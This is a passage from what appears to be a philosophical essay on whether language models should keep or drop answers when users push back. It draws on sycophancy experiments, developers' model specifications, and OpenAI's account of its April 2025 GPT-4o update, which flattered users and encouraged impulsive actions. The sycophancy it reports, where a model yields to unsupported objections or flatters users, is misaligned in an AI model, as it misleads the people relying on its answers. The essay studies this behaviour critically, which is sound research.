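Agolli then gives the agent's self-assessment some information of its own. It can use a cue that the process for keeping conclusions does not use, such as a favourable result from a fallible check of the reasoning. It approves a conclusion if the cue is present and rejects it otherwise. The 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| Signal | Cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What happens |
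|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | The agent keeps the conclusion and approves it |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | The agent keeps the conclusion but rejects it |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | The agent gives up the conclusion but approves it |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | The agent gives up the conclusion and rejects it |

The self-assessment approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones, so it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. In 57 of these, the conclusion is well-founded. Imposing the veto would therefore lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

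The self-assessment is highly accurate mainly because of the 836 cases in the last row, where the agent would have given up the conclusion anyway. Similarly, a weather app might be right on 92% of days but wrong on most of the days when it contradicts an experienced local sailor. Anyone deciding which to follow needs to know the app's accuracy on those days.

This result holds only if the signal provides information about soundness that the self-assessment lacks. If the signal added none once we knew the cue, deferring to the self-assessment would make the decisions no worse, however the designer weighed the two kinds of mistake.

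The self-assessment can still help in the 101 disputed cases. Suppose the agent is about to report its conclusions to other investigators. Verifying a conclusion deducts 0.2 points from its score but lets it withhold the conclusion if it is ill-founded. Reporting all 101 without verification would score 13 points, the 57 well-founded reports minus the 44 ill-founded ones. If the agent verified them all, it would lose 20.2 points but report only the 57 well-founded conclusions, scoring 36.8. The 39 conclusions that the agent judges justified are not worth verifying, because only one of them is ill-founded. The agent therefore does best by keeping all 140 conclusions and verifying those it judges unjustified.

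Lasonen-Aarnio might object that an agent that disregards its own criticism has a bad disposition even when it does better, but her reason for calling such a disposition bad does not apply to the dissociated agent. In discussing people who fail to do what they believe they ought to do, she explains that their disposition is bad because it would lead them to ignore good reasons as readily as bad ones. Among the conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, the dissociated agent keeps 57 of the 60 well-founded ones and only 44 of the 880 ill-founded ones.

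Other agents that look just as conflicted would benefit from the veto. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes from a shared identifier on two ledger entries that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Agolli extends the contrast to many cases by imagining two further groups of 1,000, with equally accurate warnings, in which the self-assessment rejects every conclusion and the agent keeps 140 of them. In one group, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, so the veto would lower the score from 50 to zero. In the other, only 45 are, so the veto would raise the score from −50 to zero.

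If developers reward a model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, the model might learn to give up good conclusions or to approve whatever it has already concluded, so the developers cannot tell from the agreement whether they have improved it. Agolli proposes instead that a negative self-assessment should prompt scrutiny of a conclusion, but should force its withdrawal only if there is evidence that requiring withdrawal makes the agent better at separating sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

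### Whether any system works this way

Agolli does not claim that any current system is dissociated. There is evidence that models contain information about their errors that they do not report, and that confidence influences what they do. But nobody has shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning, yet is unavailable to its self-assessment.

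The existing signals also measure correctness rather than sound reasoning, so they would favour a lucky guess of "Warsaw" for Nowak over a well-supported answer that happened to be false.

The signal in Agolli's example is also stronger than some of the measured ones. Orgad's probe had a discrimination of 0.85 on trivia questions. A signal present in 85% of good cases and 15% of bad ones would have the same discrimination, but its likelihood ratio would be only 5.7. Following it in the 1,000 cases would score −50. An agent with a graded signal could do better by keeping only the conclusions with the highest readings. In disagreements with ordinary users, for whom the threshold might be 1.3, the weaker signal would be good enough.

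To find out whether an agent is dissociated, Agolli proposes a test for double dissociation, a pattern that neuropsychologists use as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. It has two parts:

- Researchers keep the warning and the evaluator's record the same but strengthen or weaken the signal inside the agent, for example by steering its activations. The agent should change which conclusions it keeps, but its self-assessment should stay the same.
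- Researchers keep the signal the same but change the evaluator's record, perhaps telling the agent that the evaluator is right 95% of the time instead of 55%. The self-assessment should change, but the agent should go on keeping its conclusion whenever the signal is strong.

This pattern would suggest that the agent has two states with separate grounds rather than one state that it expresses inconsistently. Before calling the agent akratic, researchers would also need evidence that these states are beliefs. A model might say in reply to one prompt that a function is vulnerable, and in reply to another that its analysis does not justify that conclusion, but the prompts alone might explain the difference. Agolli would look for a model that relies on the conclusion in its further reasoning and uses its judgement that the conclusion is unjustified to decide what to verify or qualify.

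An agent could show double dissociation even if its signal had nothing to do with soundness. Agolli therefore proposes a further test on investigations whose soundness researchers already know, including some that reached true conclusions through bad reasoning or false ones through good reasoning. The researchers would independently vary whether a warning is correct, how reliable its source is and how assertively the source states it. They would measure the signal only among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. In his example, well-founded conclusions are rarer in this group, so the threshold rises from 9 to about 14.7. The signal's ratio of 19 still exceeds it.

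The two copies of a model trained on documents about Nowak and Lis would be useful here, because the researchers would know which birthplace each copy had learned and which it had guessed. The researchers could have a credible evaluator object to both answers. If a copy kept its learned answer more often than its guess, while rating both as equally unjustified, that would show the kind of gap Agolli describes.

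### What a user is owed

A user might say that 1911 is the wrong year for Curie's second prize and ask why the model disagrees. If the model has no justification to offer in this case, how well its disposition performs over thousands of conversations seems irrelevant to her question. A patient who asks why her doctor rejected her account of her symptoms would also be dissatisfied to hear that the hospital has good results.

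Philosophers have a related worry about judging beliefs by their effects on overall accuracy. Jennifer Rose Carr argues that existing accounts of how to update beliefs include a form of this epistemic consequentialism, and that related forms have caused problems for attempts to derive rules of rationality from accuracy. In an example that Lasonen-Aarnio takes from Sophie Horowitz, a woman is so afraid of spiders that she reasons badly about everything when she believes any are nearby. She manages to believe there are none, whatever the evidence, and her other beliefs improve. By the same reasoning, developers might train a model to defend one false date if this made its other answers more accurate.

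Lasonen-Aarnio replies that she evaluates a disposition by whether the beliefs that manifest it are successful, not by what else those beliefs bring about. The woman's beliefs about spiders are often false, so her disposition is bad. This reply rules out defending a false date for the sake of other answers, but it does not fully answer the user, who may be asking about one of the 45 ill-founded conclusions that even signal-guided retention keeps.

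The best answer is to separate the conclusions a model keeps from what it tells the user. About 56% of the disputed conclusions in Agolli's example are well-founded, which makes them worth keeping under his scoring rule, but he notes that a probability of 56% need not justify outright belief. Nor would it justify telling the user flatly that she is wrong. The model could instead say that it recalls 1911, that it has no source in the conversation, and that the Nobel Prize website would settle the matter. It can justify this reply now, because the reply claims no more than the model can support. Yielding would also need a justification, since a model that says "You're right, it wasn't 1911" makes a claim about the date based on an objection that gave no reasons.

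A careful reply of this kind is less useful if the model gives it every time, because the user then cannot tell which dates to check. She would learn more if the reply included the fact that about two thirds of the similar answers the model keeps after an objection turn out to be right. That figure would be a reason to take this particular answer seriously, just as a medical test's error rate is a reason to take one patient's result seriously. It would not rest on the model's word alone, provided that someone had checked the model's past answers against the facts. But a dissociated agent has no evidence of its own record, so whoever checked the answers would have to supply that evidence.

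## How models behave when users push back

Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what users believe or want, have mostly measured flip rates, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge. A flip rate alone does not show whether a model holds firm when it should. A model with a flip rate of 1% may give good answers and face weak objections, or it may ignore all objections. To tell these apart, one must also measure the model's sensitivity, meaning whether it yields more often to a well-supported objection than to an empty one, and more often when its own answer was poor.

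### Apologies and changed answers

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models' answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and history, and analysed 32,340 replies. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They also validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance by praising the objection or apologising.

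About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. Of the replies with an apology, 59% kept the original claim, compared with 68% of those without one. An apology is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its answer. An experimenter who counted every apology as caving would misclassify most of those replies, and a user might think the model had corrected a date when it had repeated the same one.

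GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 has the better disposition. Alnasser and colleagues used the same challenges whether the answer was right or wrong, and they estimate that about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, so a model that ignored every user would have done very well on those questions. Models kept factual claims about 5 percentage points more often than usual when the user complained of missing evidence, and 3 points less often when the user simply called the claim false. But none of the challenges gave a reason, so the results don't show whether the models can tell good objections from bad ones.

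### Advice from a source of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B questions with two options, such as whether a city's latitude was 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then told Gemma which option another language model had chosen and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictional, so they could vary its stated accuracy. They could also replace Gemma's first answer with "xx", so that Gemma had to decide again without seeing it. Researchers can't do this with people, because people would remember their first answers.

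When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85% of its answers if it could not see them and 39% if it could. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although having reached an answer is not new evidence for it, as Christensen argued about sums. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, so Gemma was not just repeating whatever the conversation contained.

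Contrary advice had too much influence in the other direction. Suppose Gemma is 0.9 confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the odds on Gemma's answer fall from 9 to 1 to

9 × 0.3/0.7 = 3.9 to 1

so its confidence should fall to about 0.79. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required after contrary advice, but only 1.1 times as far after advice that agreed with it.

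With two options, a Bayesian switches when her confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence, and became resistant quite abruptly above them:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

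An adviser who is right half the time on such questions is no better than a coin, yet Gemma often deferred to it.

In an ordinary conversation the first answer stays visible, so the two errors partly cancel. After contrary advice, Gemma was overconfident by an average of 0.09 when its first answer was visible and underconfident by 0.30 when that answer was hidden. This accuracy is unreliable because the errors may not be the same size in other disputes.

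Gemma yielded more often to advisers with higher stated accuracy, but the experiment measured only its sensitivity to that stated percentage. That is enough to test the equal-weight view but not Kelly's norm, because the adviser gave no first-order evidence.

### Users, experts and lookup tools

Newer models also respond to how reliable a source appears. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models chose that option far more often when the sentence attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as a textbook, than when the user claimed it. They also chose it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source endorsed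 different wrong options, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's option.

When the experimenters said that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's false claim still had about the same effect on the models. Pleasing the user therefore does not seem to explain the effect, and factual sycophancy may consist largely of giving weak testimony too much weight.

Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is true, an approach that suits a norm about justification.

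In the comparison between models, half of the questions were ones that the model had first got wrong, and for these the user or a credible source suggested the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 resists users much better by flip rate, but Sonnet 5 does better if a model should always accept the credible source and never the user's bare claim. By that standard, in 100 cases of each kind, Opus 5 would make 94 mistakes and Sonnet 5 would make 80. A model that always yielded, or never did, would make 100.

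This standard is harsh, because Kelly's view would allow a model with excellent first-order evidence to disagree with a textbook. But his view cannot fully justify Opus 5's behavior. Even if Opus 5 rejected every misleading suggestion from a credible source, it must also have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones, and so kept wrong answers.

Claims that only appear to offer support can also sway models. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer moved most of the models nearly as much as a result from the tool itself. In another test, users gave two small open models arguments with no content, such as saying that an option followed from "the key fact in the question". Qwen2.5-7B gave way to these arguments 72% of the time, compared with 38% for plain pushback.

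### Room to reason

A good disposition also depends on whether the model changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested this on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. After every answer, right or wrong, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the model could write before it gave a final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on a broad set of exam questions:

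| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | −1.3 | +5.7 |

With longer replies, the model abandoned correct answers somewhat more often, but it corrected wrong ones so much more often that being challenged improved its accuracy overall. A test that allowed only short replies would have missed most of these corrections.

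Lee derives a condition for when pushback helps. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 76%. Its first answers were right 66% of the time, so it gained.

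The formula assumes that users challenge every answer. If they mostly challenge wrong ones, *a* should be the accuracy of the challenged answers alone, and reconsidering is more likely to help. Reconsidering is less likely to help with well-documented facts. If 98% of a model's challenged answers about people like Curie are right, reconsidering improves accuracy only if the model's rate of correcting wrong answers is more than 49 times its rate of abandoning right ones. Qwen3-4B's ratio was about three, though it would probably abandon right answers less often on easy questions.

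The user always made the same objection, so Lee could not measure sensitivity to the quality of a challenge. The results do show some sensitivity to the model's own mistakes. With long replies, Qwen3-4B kept 86% of its right answers and at most 57% of its wrong ones, so it was at least 1.5 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. This ratio would pass the threshold of about 1.3 that Agolli's scoring gave for one invented group of users.

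Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the user's challenge. Qwen3-4B gave its first answer without written reasoning, so its reply to the user was its first opportunity to work through the question. A question that required recalling a date would give it much less to work through.

### Evidence and pressure on the same question

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, used 36 scenarios to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure. In one scenario, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The experimenters could add a relevant medical fact, a request for a particular conclusion from someone with an interest in the matter, both, or neither. They replaced a missing fact with an irrelevant cue, and a missing request with a mention of the same person that stated no preference.

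When the models had to support the claim, oppose it or say they were uncertain, evidence moved Qwen3-8B's answers by 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, while pressure moved them by 0.12. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.20 and 0.02. But when Qwen had to recommend an action, pressure moved its answers by 0.18 and evidence had no clear effect. Similarly, a doctor might conclude from a test that antibiotics would not help, then prescribe them because a relative asked.

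This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring how sensitive models are to the quality of a challenge, because the added facts bear on the question. Its results are less secure, though, because the models are small, many estimates are imprecise, and some differences between the models shrank or reversed when Guo and Cui changed the sampling settings.

Moral questions have no answer key, so experimenters cannot count corrections. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models arguments for positions at different distances from the models' own views on a seven-point scale. The models tended to move towards nearby positions but rarely adopted distant ones, and differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this pattern. Wang and Koch did not find the same pattern with factual questions. Distance is a good reason to dismiss Kelly's friend with the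 $450 share, but a weaker reason to dismiss a view on a moral dilemma, where a distant view may be sensible.

### Whether resisting users makes a model stubborn

If the same mechanism produces good and bad changes of answer, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues gave models instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and the models also accepted fewer claims from credible sources. Across the frontier models, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in accepted claims had a correlation of 0.87.

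They also looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. On one set of questions, Llama then gave way to plain pushback 49% of the time instead of 85%, and its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But its shift towards correct answers from reliable sources fell by 53%, measured in log-odds, while its shift towards users' wrong answers fell by only 35%. In Qwen the reductions were 25% and 42%, so the intervention weakened its response to reliable corrections less than its response to users' errors.

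Instructing a model to resist pressure can also push its answers away from what the user wants. When Guo and Cui gave Gemma 3 12B this instruction, its probability estimates moved less in the requested direction overall, but the total movement increased because some estimates now moved the opposite way. A measure that counted only agreement with the user would show an improvement, even though the user's wishes were still affecting the answers. Gemma did better when the instruction also told it to update on evidence. Its response to evidence under pressure rose by 23 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. The results for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to confirm this.

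Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activations towards keeping its answers. This eliminated caving, which had affected 6.1% of right answers, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had no room to reason in this test, and other results suggest that caving and self-correction are less closely linked when there is room to reason.

Lee also tried applying the steering only where an internal signal predicted that the first answer was right. The signal had a discrimination of 0.81, which is respectable compared with the results of the abstention and probing experiments. The best version still improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, whereas a perfect signal would have improved it by 6.9.

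## Warrant that rests on the developers' evidence

The internal signal in Lee's experiment was too weak to pick out the answers that Qwen3-4B should have defended. A model's developers may have better evidence, because they can ask it thousands of questions, check its answers against reliable sources, and count how often it is right.

In Lehrer's original case, Mr Truetemp knows nothing about the accurate temperature device in his head. Suppose that before implanting the device, the surgeon compared it with good thermometers 1,000 times and found it right to within a degree 990 times, but she never told Truetemp. He now believes that it is 104 degrees, and a friend says it isn't. Truetemp can offer no more support for his belief than he could in the original case, but the surgeon has excellent evidence that his beliefs about the temperature are usually true.

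That evidence could matter in several ways. "Warrant" is a broad term for whatever makes a belief a good one to hold, whether or not the believer can cite it. Truetemp's belief might have warrant because a well-designed device produced it. The warrant might depend on the surgeon's reliability as well as on what happens in Truetemp's head. Or his belief might be no better than before, and only the surgeon's decision to implant the device might be warranted. Each possibility has a counterpart when a model answers 1911 and a user replies "that's wrong".

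### Warrant from good design

Alvin Plantinga thinks reliability is not enough for warrant, because a process can be reliable by accident. He imagines a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. A belief caused this way is always true, but the man has no evidence for it, and it seems to be true only by luck. Plantinga therefore explains warrant in terms of proper function. Roughly, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in an environment that suits them, according to a good design plan aimed at true beliefs.

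Truetemp's belief has a stronger claim to warrant than the lesion patient's, because the surgeon built the device to be accurate. The answer 1911 would have a stronger claim too, if the developers designed the model to recall facts correctly. The account also explains why malfunctions matter. Suppose Claude's most probable word had been a wrong date, and the fault had removed it, leaving 1911 as the answer. That answer would be true, but it would have no warrant because a malfunction produced it.

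It is less clear that a model's design aims at truth. Plantinga notes that a seriously ill person may be more optimistic than her evidence allows because optimism helps people recover. Her mind may be working as it should, but this part of its design aims at survival. A language model's design also has mixed aims. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company considers when choosing what to reward in training: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its guidelines, and whether users like them. Training might aim a model's recall mainly at truth and its handling of objections partly at approval. The answer 1911 could then have warrant when the model first gives it, while a later "You're right, it wasn't 1911" would have none, even if every part of the model worked as designed.

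On this account, however, the surgeon's 1,000 comparisons add nothing to the warrant of Truetemp's belief. An untested device of equally good design would give it just as much warrant. The tests do give other people a reason to think that his belief has warrant.

Tyler Burge's notion of entitlement does not depend on the tests either. An entitlement is a warrant that someone can have without understanding it or being able to bring it to mind, like a small child's warrant for trusting her eyesight. Burge extends this to testimony, arguing that a person may accept what she understands and is told is true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. If that applies to models, a model may accept the date in its training text without being able to cite the text. But it may also accept the user's statement that the date is wrong. Entitlement explains how a thinker can be warranted in accepting something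 without having reasons for it, but it gives little help when two things she is entitled to accept conflict.

### Warrant from other people's reliability

Sanford Goldberg extends reliabilism to include thinking done by people other than the believer. Suppose a man asks his wife when the train leaves, and she says nine o'clock. She may have just read the timetable, or she may be guessing but sound the same. If only the man's own listening and judging count, his belief is equally justified in both cases. Goldberg counts the wife's thinking as part of the process that produced the belief, so the man is better justified when she has read the timetable. Goldberg also gives a role to the adults around small children, who correct or screen out many falsehoods the children would otherwise believe.

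Goldberg's approach can include both the developers' choice of training text, which Goldman's original theory left out, and the work of the biographers who wrote the text. This gives it an advantage over ordinary reliabilism, which might have to treat the answers about Curie and Jan Nowak alike. On Goldberg's approach they differ, because the answer 1911 goes back to people who knew the date, while nobody who knew Nowak's birthplace contributed to the answer about him.

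It is doubtful whether the people who test a finished model belong to this extended process, since the model had already learned the date when they arrived. Their work affects the process only if someone acts on the results, for example by retraining the model or discarding a bad version. The extended theory also leaves the objection unanswered. The husband should reconsider if a station clerk tells him that the train leaves at ten, however carefully his wife read the timetable.

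### Warrant for the developers' decision

A manufacturer that has tested a smoke alarm may have good reason to make it sound at a certain level of smoke, but nobody infers that the alarm has a justified belief that there is a fire. Similarly, developers might find that a model is nearly always right about well-documented dates, and that most users who reject those dates without giving a reason are mistaken. They would then have good reason to train the model to stand by such dates.

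Of the three positions, only this one requires the developers' evidence. Without the tests, training the model to hold firm would be a gamble, even if it turned out well. The position also does not require models to have beliefs.

The developers' evidence gives less support to the single disputed answer, though. The developers may never have thought about Curie's second prize, just as the surgeon has no view about today's temperature. They are warranted in believing that the model will do better overall if it keeps answers of this kind, but that doesn't show that the model has met Kelly's norm or Lackey's in this conversation. The case for holding firm also depends on how good the developers' tests are.

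### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should assert only what it believes, base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic considers deliberately vague answers meant to placate people "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty.

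A model that withdrew 1911 just to calm a user would violate these standards. But a model that cannot tell good reasons from fluency will struggle to know when it has good reason to disagree with an expert. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but accepts that rules make more sense where judgement may not be robust enough. If premise (3) is true, a rule is plausibly justified for recalled answers. Anthropic already limits the role of Claude's confidence in another area. It wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even when confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could have given it mistaken views or harmful values.

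OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says that an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a user's claim that Curie's prize was not in 1911. OpenAI announced a larger revision on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now be transparent about what they know and do not know. They may adopt a particular viewpoint if a user asks for it, but, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), they should not infer that preference only from what they think the user wants to hear.

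*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about two opposite faults. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails users where they most need its abilities, but one that privately decides what they really want replaces their judgement with its own. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a disagreement in which the model recalls a date but has no source for it and does not know who the user is.

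Both companies admit that their models fall short. Anthropic promises to report the gaps in places such as its system cards, which describe its safety tests of new models. CNA reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. The two documents are therefore evidence of the designers' aims, which matter on Plantinga's account, but only tests can show whether the designers have achieved them.

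### What developers measure

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec in 596 short conversations covering 225 of its points. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

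This is weak evidence about any particular disposition. The suite averages fewer than three conversations per point, and a model that followed an instruction only half the time would still pass three tests in a row one time in eight. Guo and Wolfe call the suite a "low-resolution view" and warn that the scores do not reflect how important each situation is or how often it arises. Compliance also does not guarantee accuracy, since a model could express doubt whenever the Model Spec required it and still get many dates wrong.

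Tests of a single disposition can reveal more. Anthropic studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Anthropic described these subjects as exceptions, which a single average would have hidden.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

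Developers can also miss a bad disposition despite extensive testing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

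The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

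The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If ratings favour agreeable answers, training on them can make a model more agreeable, and the model will then score better in a trial that counts ratings. Similarly, if the surgeon had adjusted Truetemp's device to match a faulty thermometer, testing it with the same thermometer would not reveal the error. A Stanford study in *Science*, described in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, suggests the fault is common. Eleven models took people's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did, and the 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers.

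OpenAI also faced a disagreement between its measurements and its expert testers. The measurements did not cover what the testers had noticed, which made them a bad reason to dismiss the testers. So OpenAI had plenty of evidence that users would like the update, but little about whether the model would tell users when they were wrong.

On Plantinga's account, this failure differs from the faults on Anthropic's servers because those servers were not working as their designers intended, whereas the updated GPT-4o may have been doing what its rewards had trained it to do. Its recall of dates might have been as good as before. The developers' evidence that a model can recall the date of Curie's prize therefore does not show that it will keep to that date when a user objects, so they need to test both.

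OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release, even when other measurements look good. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI also updated ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to use less flattering language. That change need not affect which answers a model keeps, since models often praise or apologise to a user while repeating their original claim.

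### From the tests to one conversation

Even a test of the right disposition yields an average, which raises the generality problem again. Developers can reduce the problem by reporting separate results for famous and obscure people, or for objections with and without reasons. They can't remove it, because finer groups need more test questions and some differences within groups will always remain.

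The same disposition can also have different effects in testing and in use. Suppose that a model keeps 90% of its right answers after an objection and 30% of its wrong ones. If developers object to equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 75% of the answers it keeps will be right. But if users object mostly when they know better, so that only 20% of the challenged answers are right, the figure falls to 43%. Developers therefore need to know which answers users challenge, and they can learn this only from use. Guo and Wolfe add that their conversations are simple and everyday, without tricks or attacks, and that they still plan to cover longer ones.

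The model may change too. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. The company did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A record from March might describe a model that users no longer had in May.

Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the models. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the model with the highest score. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI did compare the grading guidelines with human judgements on sample responses. Academic tests of pushback provide an independent check, though outside researchers rarely see how the public uses a model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that a company will sometimes publish evidence against itself, but OpenAI did so after the fault had become obvious.

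A user usually cannot inspect the evidence. The developers' decision can still be warranted, just as a regulator can be right to approve a drug whose trial data patients never see. But the user has reason to believe the company's figures only as far as she has reason to trust the company, and the company's trustworthiness is in dispute. On 14 October 2026, according to Tom's Guide, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable to keep people using it. Outsiders can at least try the conversations in a published test themselves.

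### Telling a model its own record

Suppose the surgeon tells Truetemp about the device and her 990 successes. He now has a reason to believe that it is 104 degrees, and he can give his friend that reason. Developers could do the same for a model by putting its record into the instructions it processes before each conversation. In the earlier invented example, the record would show that most of the challenged answers about well-documented facts were right, but very few of those about obscure people were. A model given this record would have a reason to keep its answer of 1911 and withdraw its answer about Nowak.

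Such a record would give the model a well-founded estimate of its own reliability. Without one, on Kelly's view, the model had little to set against an unknown user's opinion. The record would also meet Lackey's requirement for information about the model's own functioning that the user does not have. It would satisfy Independence, because the developers compiled it before the dispute and it does not depend on the year having been 1911. It would also partly replace the long experience that lets Sally trust her memory.

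The developers' evidence would then be only partly the model's own. The developers know which questions they asked, how they checked the answers and where the model failed, while the model has only a few percentages. Similarly, if Truetemp's surgeon tested the device only in summer and didn't tell him, Truetemp will trust it too much in winter.

Premise (3) could still be true of this model. The record would not show whether a particular answer came from good training text or from a guess, and the model would stand by its wrong answers on well-documented facts as well as its right ones. But it could follow a different norm, one that permits holding firm on kinds of question where one's record is good. It would then only need to recognise what kind of question it is answering. This is easier than judging its own grounds, though it could still misclassify a question about Curie's childhood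 piano teacher.

Current models may not use such a record well, given how badly Gemma weighed its advisers' stated accuracy. The developers would have to retest the model with the record in its instructions, because adding the record might change how the model responds to objections, which would make the record out of date.

### Whether relying on the record is circular

Jonathan Vogel describes a driver who has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. Each time she looks at it, she forms a belief about what it reads and infers from that how much petrol is in the tank. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning gives no support to that conclusion, because she has only compared the gauge with itself.

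A model would make the same mistake if it concluded that it was usually right because it still agreed with its past answers. The developers' record avoids this problem if they checked the answers against a source other than the model, such as the Nobel archives. The record becomes more like the driver's as the model contributes more to its own assessment. If the developers used the model to write the answer key, for example, its consistent errors would be marked correct.

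The model must still rely on its own abilities to read the record and apply it to the question about Curie. William Alston argued that people face a similar problem with perception, since nobody can show that the senses are reliable without at some point relying on them. This reliance does little harm in the Curie dispute, because the user has questioned the model's memory for dates, not its ability to read a percentage.

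How the model gets the record of its accuracy therefore matters. If the figures are in its instructions, it can use what it reads to support what it recalls. If it learned them in training, it has to rely on its recall as evidence that its recall is good, and a model that invents dates might also invent a record that overstates its accuracy.

The user could also reply that the record is false or only advertising. The model's memory of the date and its reading of the instructions would not settle that dispute. Unless the model can find an independent test, both it and the user have only the company's word for the record.
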